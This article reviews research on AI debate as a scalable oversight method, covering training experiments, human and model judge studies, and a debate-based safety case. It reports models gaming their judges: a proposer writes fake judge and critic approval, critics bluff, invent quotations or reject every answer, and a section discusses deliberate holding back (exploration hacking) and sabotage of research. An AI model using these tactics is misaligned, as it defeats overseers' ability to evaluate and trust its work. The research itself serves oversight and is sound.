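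The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training. It gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement, except in one comparison run where the proposer trained on them directly. That run gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve.

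| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on test problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Stays roughly level |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | Stays roughly level |

Before rounding, debate gained 2.11 of a possible 4.67 points over the baseline, or about 45%. That share is uncertain because it depends on a single run with correct answers. The debate group also combines runs with three limits on the critic's length and a fourth run with other instructions. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

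Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse, so a developer watching the reward would have kept training. With debate, training past the peak did little harm.

### How the baseline fooled the judge

Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the two are unrelated. Accuracy can be high even when the judge accepts most wrong solutions. For example, if 75 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all of them along with 20 of the 25 wrong ones, it is right 80% of the time, but its correlation with the truth is only 0.40. This correlation fell steadily during training in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

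The baseline proposer learned to write comments as if they came from the judge or an imaginary critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile while the boss keeps adding new ones. Letter 8 of nine is finished by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come next and answered 128. It then invented a critic who found no flaws and a judge who approved, and noted that this was an easy win. The real judge accepted the solution. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 could arrive at any point in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch.

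Invented approval is presumably less useful when a real critic is about to object. In one debate about two thirds of the way through training, the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. It answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that no three positive numbers could produce the proposer's value, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

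Tricks that fool a judge also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems, while the baseline's reward fell less. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas much of mathematics is specific to the question.

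### What debate added to the cost

Debate needed more training steps than the baseline to reach its peak. Two players that learn at the same time can destabilise each other, so the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, to a quarter. Only about half of each batch consisted of the proposer's solutions, because the rest was used to train the critic. Sharing one network may also make the two roles interfere with each other, but separate networks would double the memory needed.

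Kenton and colleagues intend to keep only the proposer's first answer once training is over, so the critic doesn't have to run when people use the model. They care little about the quality of the critic's arguments, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case as strongly as possible whatever the truth is.

Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, and the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, a basic form of decomposition that should have made checking easier, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting rules took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics.

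### The word limit as a restriction on the search

The critic had to keep its critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward if it went over. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate because the judge tended to believe long critiques, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

In the terms used for other methods, the 150-word limit on critiques is a restricted hypothesis class. It helps by excluding texts that win through length alone. It doesn't make the search small, since there are about 10^1000 possible critiques of 150 words (200 tokens), compared with 10^5000 texts of two pages, and nobody could search either set exhaustively.

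The 150-word limit also excludes some good critiques. The critic can spend as long as it likes looking for a flaw, but 150 words may not be enough to explain every flaw it finds. They are enough for a wrong sign or an impossible value, but perhaps not for a contradiction between distant parts of a long proof, or a conflict between two contract clauses that becomes clear only after the reader has followed several definitions. The proposer's solution has no such limit. A proposer could therefore learn to make mistakes that take many words to explain, since the critic would rarely win by pointing them out. Kenton and colleagues recognise that the limit may keep the critic from explaining subtle errors, and call for less restrictive ways to balance the game.

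Keeping a critic brief doesn't make it honest either. At 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debates, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. Critics also learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem's numbers were real or complex. These complaints sometimes swayed a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. A word limit that suits one judge may also need adjusting for the next, which could have weaknesses that a critic can exploit in 50 words.

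*RLAC* (2025) describes another way to discourage false criticism. The critic names a test that it expects the proposer's output to fail, and an external validator checks whether it does. The critic is rewarded only if the failure is real, so a false accusation earns no reward, however persuasive it is. This works well for computer programs, where the validator can run the test. For a policy report, the validator would have to judge whether a criticism was fair, which is most of the judge's job in a debate.

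### Instructions, rewards and weaker judges

In most runs, the critic was instructed to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. The reward had overridden the instructions, and the critic had learned the same tactics as one told to present the strongest case against every solution.

Training could also override bad instructions. The researchers told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it complied, but it didn't always hide what it was doing, and one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training it was solving the problems properly and reached about the usual peak accuracy, both with and without a critic. By contrast, a critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors, perhaps because that tactic also earned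 rewards. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model that had acquired a bad goal in earlier training might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

To weaken the judge, they switched off its private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge could hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debate. Without a critic, the proposer soon learned to exploit the judge. A critique slowed the exploitation, and a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With both, accuracy came close to what the standard judge achieved with a critique alone. The standard judge gained nothing from a rebuttal in preliminary runs.

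This is encouraging for longer debates, although the debates were poor. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer replied with accusations in capital letters.

### Critics who attacked every solution

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment at about the same time. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. In the shorter version of the debate, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the longer one, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal and the critic replied a final time. A run of 100 training steps cost about $250.

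The proposer's accuracy rose in every version. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on correct answers. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the methods were hard to tell apart, because that judge could classify the solutions almost perfectly from the start. These results come from one run of each version, and the researchers put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline.

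Meanwhile, in the longer version, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 steps as it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution, calling it incomplete or below the standard of a proof. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first reply and attack in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The Qwen judge became less reliable in the same way, but more slowly.

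The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected its correct work. This was possible because training compares several attempts at the same question, so right answers only need to do better than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Right solutions usually lose, but they win five times as often as wrong ones, so training favours them.

However, the signal becomes faint. Wells and colleagues used eight attempts per question. If four are right and the judge accepts or rejects each one, all eight lose about 60% of the time, and in those cases the proposer learns nothing from the question. A critic that persuaded the judge to reject everything would stop the proposer from learning at all.

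### Why the two experiments differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debating model | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, eight verdicts | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Left room for improvement | Largely within the model's ability |
| Maximum length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or under 600 words |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose, then stayed level | Rose |
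| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer than in the baseline | Fell as the critic learned |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. Qwen3-30B had largely mastered MATH before training began, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems could also encourage bad criticism. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 5% of debates before an accurate judge, so the easiest way to win more is to attack correct solutions.

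The word limit may matter at least as much. When the DeepMind critics had no limit, they dominated the judge even on harder problems, much as the Qwen critics did. Training Qwen3-30B again with a 100-word limit would help separate the two explanations. The judge probably matters too, since DeepMind's weakened judge also fell for bluffs.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game, in which the critic speaks last and gains only when the judge rejects the solution. DeepMind's main version has the same two rules, so they can't by themselves explain the difference between the experiments, but they may explain why critics in both drifted towards bluffing. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and having both sides submit their final statements at the same time.

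### Does the critic have to learn?

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also trained the proposer against critics that did not learn. This worked no better than having no critic, so they concluded that training both players together is essential. Arcadia Alignment had found almost the opposite in its best-of-N search, where an ordinary critic usually led to better solutions and picking its most damaging critiques added almost nothing.

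Neither finding is firm, because DeepMind's paper gives no figures for the untrained critics and Arcadia Alignment describes its own evidence as inconclusive. Both findings could still be right, since the experiments differ in several ways that might matter.

The most plausible reason is that, over thousands of questions, a proposer can learn what gets past the judge and a critic that never changes, just as the baseline proposer learned what gets past the judge alone. Best-of-N gives it no chance to learn this. If so, an untrained critic should help early in training and then gradually stop helping. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one.

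Alternatively, training may have mainly taught the DeepMind critic to stop conceding. An untrained critic that follows its instructions and often confirms solutions would let many wrong answers through. In that case, firmer instructions might achieve much of the same effect with far less compute.

The training runs also used fewer critiques than the best-of-N search. An ordinary critic wrote 50 critiques of each solution in the search, but each training attempt received only one, so a single weak critique could decide the reward.

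The untrained critics may also have been too weak compared with the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of debaters and judges, and debate helped in the three where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the critic's claims in those three. In the other two, the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement itself as evidence, and debate had no effect. DeepMind's model began training slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems, so an early version might have been little help as a critic.

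It isn't clear what the trained critic learned. Kenton and colleagues matched players from different stages of training against each other. For roughly the first quarter of training, later critics won more often against the same proposer. This shows that they had become more persuasive, but not that they had become better at finding errors.

A separate experiment suggests that the critic had more trouble convincing the judge than finding errors. The researchers kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time with the correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was right when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent or too unlikely to change its initial assessment.

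Training both players doesn't guarantee progress either. When Guan and Hou trained small models on prover–estimator debate, neither player clearly improved. A direct test of whether training the critic matters would train one proposer against a fixed critic and another against a learning critic, with the same model, judge, word limit and number of steps. Wells and colleagues didn't include a fixed critic in their comparison, but they list adding one as a priority.

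### What these experiments leave untested

Both experiments used mathematics because researchers can look up the answers. On tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research or summarizing very long documents, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely plausible. Kenton and colleagues propose training small models on such tasks and using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of known answers. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge used in training, but not errors that both judges share.

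Testing debate on mathematics problems with a single final answer may also understate what it can do. The DeepMind judge had to decide whether the answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if the critic exposed a bad step, the answer could still be correct, and the judge might have to solve the whole problem to find out. Debate then loses part of its advantage, which is that the judge has to check only one small point.

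The gap between judge and debater was narrow. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems alone, and the best debate training brought the proposer to 74.7%. Both models also came from the same family and had probably learned from similar data. Kenton and colleagues argue that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would keep the gap fairly small. Their results provide little evidence about how well people can judge work far beyond their own ability.

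No people judged debates in either experiment. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates in each training step, or 51,200 over 100 steps. At three minutes per debate, one person would need 64 working weeks to judge them all. Kenton and colleagues consider human verdicts impractical for long tasks, in which a single attempt can run to millions of tokens. They would have people design the debate rules and audit the results while a model judges the debates. The auditors would still need to recognise when the model had judged a debate wrongly.

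## How well humans and weaker models judge debates

If a model judges the debates during training and people only audit it, the method depends on how often people judge debates correctly and whether weaker models are as accurate. Most of the evidence comes from experiments without training, in which researchers produce debates on questions with known answers, show them to a judge and count the correct verdicts.

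### What a human verdict costs

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates between people, most of them students from New York University's debate team. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, which takes around four minutes to read. The judge also has to weigh the evidence and write questions, so 15 minutes per verdict is a reasonable estimate. The debaters need longer because each first reads a story of roughly 5,000 words. In total, one debate probably takes more than an hour of human time. In OpenAI's physics tests, the judge alone could spend an hour.

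One person would need more than six working years to judge every debate in the training run by Wells and colleagues if each verdict took 15 minutes instead of three. Hiring more judges would shorten the wait but not remove it, because each training step requires 512 verdicts before the next can begin. With 128 judges, training would pause for an hour at every step, and judging 100 steps would take them two and a half working weeks. Elasky and colleagues note that developers usually collect human labels separately from training. Those labels describe the outputs of an earlier version of the model, so they become less useful as the model changes.

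Michael and colleagues made judges pay for extra time. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each of two answers and decided whether to continue. The final score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds.

A judge who assigns 80% probability to the right answer has to reach about 83% to offset the penalty for one more round. Without this penalty, the debaters could eventually have shown the judge the entire story. But judges also made errors by stopping too soon. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching answers, so the debaters had no chance to respond to the judge's final reasoning.

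The practical alternative is to train a reward predictor, as in RLHF, on human verdicts from a small set of debates. Researchers test it on debates it hasn't seen, then use it to supply the reward for the full training run. Collecting 2,000 verdicts at 15 minutes each would take one person 500 hours, or about twelve working weeks. People also need to judge some new debates during training, because the debaters will learn arguments that weren't in the first set.

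The predictor will reproduce people's mistakes and add some of its own. Suppose people choose the right one of two answers 84% of the time, and the predictor's choice matches theirs 90% of the time. If the mismatches are independent of people's mistakes, the predictor will be right about 77% of the time.

### Hidden text and visible text

In the first experiments with human judges, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for competing answers to hard questions from the reading test QuALITY. Neither one nor two turns of argument made them more accurate. A year later, Michael and colleagues used the same test but hid the story from the judges, who saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotes they chose. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, where a single person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Debates were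 also about a third shorter than consultancies. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), the judges again could not see the story, and debate between models raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for weaker model judges. Later that year, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) added mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped on the hidden-text tasks, but results on the others were mixed.

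When the judge can't see the source text, debate can help simply by quoting useful parts of it. Real supervisors can often open the document themselves but struggle to understand it or don't have time to read it all. The 2024 results are therefore less encouraging for oversight than the 88% figure makes them look. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspected that part of the difficulty came from the model judges, which had been trained far more on answering questions than on judging debates.

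The debate format may also matter. In most of these experiments, the debaters wrote ordinary prose and did not have to split their claims into parts that the judge could check. OpenAI had already given up on free-text debates in its physics tests. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also study the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

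### Judges who start with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested judges on debates with no hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, the idea of organisms built from mirror-image molecules. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false.

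Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Someone who believes this will probably also think that American policy on such aircraft in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

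The human judges were online volunteers without expertise in the topics. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 answers correct) before the debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it. In consultancy, where the judge could question a single model, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was still low. Coin tosses would get at least 53 of 92 answers right about one time in eleven. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group and finished only nine points above it. Debate seems to have corrected many false beliefs without making people reliable judges of these questions.

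People who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more than the others, although a difference that small could easily be chance. Confidence after the debate was more informative. People who had read a debate on the statements they judged were right in 61.3% of their verdicts. When they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% of their verdicts were right, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident. A developer who wanted to train a judge on these more reliable verdicts would have to collect almost four for each one kept.

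Voting also helped. When small groups voted after reading the debate, with confident members' votes counting more, the group's answer was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Voting is simpler to organise than discussion, but it still multiplies the human time per verdict by the size of the group.

Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different statement on the same topic after the debate. For example, after a debate about American policy, they might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight. People were right 58.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), compared with 50.6% before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result wasn't statistically significant.

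### Why the models gained less

The model judges started from a very different position. This table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no beliefs to hold:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
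| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The paper's title is accurate about who corrected their judgments, but a developer choosing a judge from this table would still prefer most of the models to people. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which got worse, finished 21 points ahead of people. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so most of the models had little to learn from a debate. That also makes the task a poor imitation of oversight, where the judge needs help because it doesn't know the answer.

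To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved further towards whichever belief it was assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the false belief, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But Carro and colleagues had told the models to answer from their assigned point of view and also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that some of these results may therefore reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

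Carro and colleagues also put seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave them different beliefs and let them discuss each debate. Copies in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and invented personalities, where judges in the minority gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personalities. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably improve accuracy.

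*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study in which people judged claims about COVID-19, found a different pattern in who benefits. Debate helped judges who began with mainstream views most, raising their accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered the accuracy of a similar group from 63.4% to 55.9%. Accuracy fell most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when the consultant argued against what a mainstream judge already believed. Debate helped sceptical judges mainly by making them less overconfident.

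Listening to one persuasive model could make these people less accurate, because their initial views were more often right than wrong. Most volunteers in the debate group of Carro and colleagues' experiment began with the wrong answer, so they had more room to improve. A developer can't tell in advance which group the judges will resemble on a new question, but in both experiments, hearing the other side protected people better than questioning a single adviser.

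### When a critique helps a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict whether debate will help a model judge. The judge could read the task and the proposer's answer, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended the answer it had chosen, which is a fairer baseline than making the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time.

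They measured judges by macro-F1, which scores a judge separately on right and wrong answers, then averages the two scores. An improvement can look larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it never identifies a wrong answer. If it instead rejects 15 of the 30 wrong answers and seven of the right ones, its accuracy rises by eight points and its macro-F1 by 30.

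In the three pairings of debater and judge where debate helped, it raised this score by 7 to 16 points. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% | 98% |
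| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Only the first three pairings had a critic that was better than the judge and a judge that tested the critic's claims, for example by running a proposed counterexample through the program. In those pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. In the other two, the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise.

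Elasky and colleagues tested whether debaters help their judges when they are better at checking answers than at producing them. They rejected this explanation because every debating model was better at checking, including the two that didn't help. A debater's usefulness depended instead on how well it checked answers compared with the judge. For example, a critic that can identify 80% of wrong answers is little use to a judge that can already do so alone.

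Where debate helped, the main effect was that judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often than in consultancy. Accepting a wrong answer is the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards the proposer for bad work, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant with its own answer didn't match the gain from debate, so the extra computation can't explain that gain.

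In the three successful pairings, verdicts after the full debate, including rebuttals, matched verdicts after the critic's opening statement in 94% to 99% of cases. For labelling answers, the rebuttals can therefore be dropped, leaving one answer, one independent critique and one verdict. Elasky and colleagues limit this conclusion to judging finished answers, because later speeches might still be useful in training. In Google DeepMind's training runs, a rebuttal did help a weakened judge.

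Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic's advantage also coincided with the judge's willingness to check, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, updated in June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics and described the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge. That fits the programming results, where the judge that solved 65% of problems on its own benefited and those that solved 59% and 52% did not. But the judges that benefited on the grid puzzles solved only 13% and 29% of them, so any such minimum would have to differ between tasks.

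The critic in these experiments could also agree with the proposer, and both could win, which makes it more like an honest reviewer than an opponent. In the 2026 experiments, critics trained to win rarely conceded and learned to exploit the judge. Before using debate to label answers, a developer can measure whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, but would have to repeat the test as the critic learns.

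### What happens as the gap grows

These results suggest that the debaters should be better than the judge, though perhaps not by too much. Carro and colleagues note that, in the 2024 experiments without hidden text, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. In their own results, Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and the small open models too far behind. The human judges don't fit this pattern well, because they still benefited even though the gap was presumably largest for them.

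Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested weak judges on expert-level exam questions on which two stronger models disagreed and at least one was right. After a standard debate, judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as picking one of the two answers at random. Accuracy rose to 62.1% with their proposed alternative, in which the models look together for the exact point on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer.

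The gain depends mostly on the stronger models, because the judge will usually accept the answer they agree on, whether it is right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Their method is sensible for getting better answers from honest models, but it removes the opponent that debate relies on to expose a dishonest one.

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap. They had many pairs of models play four games, one of which was debate, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. In debate, the judge wins by choosing the right side. If J is the judge's rating in this game and D is the debaters' rating, the standard chess formula gives

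P(the judge is right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

The judge is right half the time when the ratings are equal and 76% of the time with a 200-point lead. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Supporters of debate would hope for this result, because any improvement in the dishonest debater should come with an equal improvement in its opponent. Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On a fourth, BoolQ, general ability made little difference to performance in either role.

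The estimates for larger gaps are much less encouraging. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, debate has an estimated success rate of 51.7%, just above the 50% that a judge would achieve by choosing at random, and the rate approaches 50% as the gap widens. The other three games involve finding a hidden enemy, detecting sabotaged code and preventing an AI's escape. Their estimated success rates are lower, at most 13.5%, but random players almost never win these games.

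These figures already assume the best number of intermediate overseers, and they rely on linear extrapolation from the ratings of existing models. The debaters followed instructions and were not trained to mislead the judge, and Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect which style of answer people like. The exact figure of 51.7% therefore deserves little weight.

An accuracy close to 50% would still be a serious problem for human oversight, because detecting such a small advantage over guessing takes many verdicts. About 170 verdicts are enough for the 95% margin of error to exclude guessing at 57.6% accuracy, but 51.7% accuracy requires about 3,300, or more than 800 hours of judging at 15 minutes each.

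## What a safety case based on debate requires of the search

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for future models that cross certain capability thresholds. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Marie Buhl, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues wrote at the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, outlines one for a model that learns through debate. Much of the evidence it calls for doesn't exist yet, but it sets out what a developer would have to establish, including how well the search for good arguments has to work.

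The setting is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research. One copy advises the staff and can't run code. Another copy works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper. The staff then reset the datacentre. The main danger considered is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking experimental data. The sketch covers technical questions and leaves out value judgements.

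The company trains the model through prover–estimator debate and keeps training it while it is in use. Each answer and action is debated, on a question such as whether it is the right next step. A version of the model trained as a checker then debates the finished paper several times, and the staff use the paper only if it passes every debate.

### The premises

Buhl and colleagues base the safety case on four main claims. The table splits their claim about training in two, because training may fail to find good strategies even when they exist.

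| | Premise | Does it depend on the search? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debaters with realistic computing power can play close to the best strategies. | No. It needs a proof that such debaters exist. |
| 2 | Training has produced debaters that play this well. | Yes, entirely. |
| 3 | When both debaters play this well, at most a small share of answers, ε′, is wrong. | No, but it is useless if training has failed. |
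| 4 | Continued training keeps the share of wrong answers below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the model is in use. | Yes. Training has to keep finding good arguments on new tasks. |
| 5 | In this setting, a model with error rate ε can't cause unacceptable harm. | Partly. The checker's own training has to succeed. |

If all five hold, the agent is honest enough to use in this setting. "Honest" here means only that the agent gives correct answers. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a paper made of true but subtly misleading statements might still pass.

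Because nobody can test the third premise by looking up the right answers, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge consider every path through them. They assume that this procedure would mostly reach the truth, and that debate gets nearly the same result from a single path. The second assumption may fail when arguments are obfuscated, because a flaw that would be exposed by considering every path can stay hidden on one. Irving hopes to see more debate experiments with human participants and datasets that probe for such arguments.

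The full procedure could also be wrong. A debater might change the meaning of a term between subclaims. Cross-examination was designed to catch this, but prover–estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

Human judgement is another weak point. A model would imitate people's verdicts during training, so both the verdicts and its imitation of them must be free of large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out, although the learning theory of debate shows that in some settings a few wrong verdicts lead to many more wrong answers. They don't know how small the systematic errors would have to be, and they expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

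### Arguments that training never tries

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model writes. Suppose a critic would produce a certain kind of winning argument once in a million debates. The run by Wells and colleagues included 51,200 debates, so such an argument would have had about a 5% chance of appearing even once. If it never appeared, the reward would contain no information about it.

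Training can sometimes lead a critic to a flaw in small steps. A critic that points to roughly the right part of a proof may win slightly more often than one that complains at random, and it can then learn to be more precise. But when the critic has to find an input that breaks a program, an accurate judge gives no credit for one that almost works, so the reward doesn't guide the critic towards one that does.

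A model may also reach correct conclusions that it can't argue for. For example, experience with thousands of similar experiments might let it detect that a result is wrong without enabling it to give a chain of reasons that a judge could follow. Buhl and colleagues mention this as one reason training might take impractically long to reach good play.

Training can end in a local equilibrium, in which neither debater gains from a small change in strategy, but the safety case needs something close to a global equilibrium, in which neither gains much from any change. For example, a critic might win 30% of debates with the arguments it has tried, when it would win 60% with one it has never tried. Its reward would stop rising at 30%, just as it would if 30% were the best possible.

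The sketch offers little evidence that training would find the global equilibrium. In small games whose strategies fit in a table, a computer can find an equilibrium quickly. Buhl and colleagues call this weak evidence because debate is not such a game, and they have no good evidence that training won't get stuck.

### Models that hold back on purpose

A model might also deliberately avoid a winning argument so that training never reinforces it, which is called exploration hacking. Suppose a critic can find a certain kind of flaw in one debate out of ten, but hides such flaws from people by mentioning them in only one debate out of 100 million. Training will then almost certainly never include an example of the critic pointing one out.

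Self-play makes this harder to notice. A proposer that fakes a result loses only if the critic objects, and the critic may be a copy of the same network, with the same reasons not to object. If it doesn't object, it loses a debate it could have won, and to an observer the proposer appears to have done good work.

Buhl and colleagues hope to avoid the difficult question of what a model's goals are. If they could mostly trust the reward, they would only need to show that the model is getting most of the reward available. They call such evidence an exploration guarantee, but they don't know how to get it. The reward has to be mostly trustworthy because a model that explores thoroughly under a bad judge will find more ways to fool the judge. They describe their view that exploration hacking is the main threat to training as "mostly a hunch", and add that researchers know very little about how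 serious the problem is.

### What could rule out holding back

Buhl and colleagues suggest, among other things, looking for circumstances in which the model would answer differently. If its answers get worse when only the description of a task changes, the model can do better than the worse answers suggest. But a model that held back equally under both descriptions would show no difference, however much it held back.

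A developer could also use best-of-N sampling on a weaker model it trusts to set a lower limit on how well a more capable model should do after training. For example, if the trusted model's best reply out of 100 beats a proposer 70% of the time and the stronger critic wins only 55%, something has gone wrong with the critic. This test can't reveal arguments that the trusted model wouldn't find in 100 attempts, which are the ones a company would want a superhuman critic to find.

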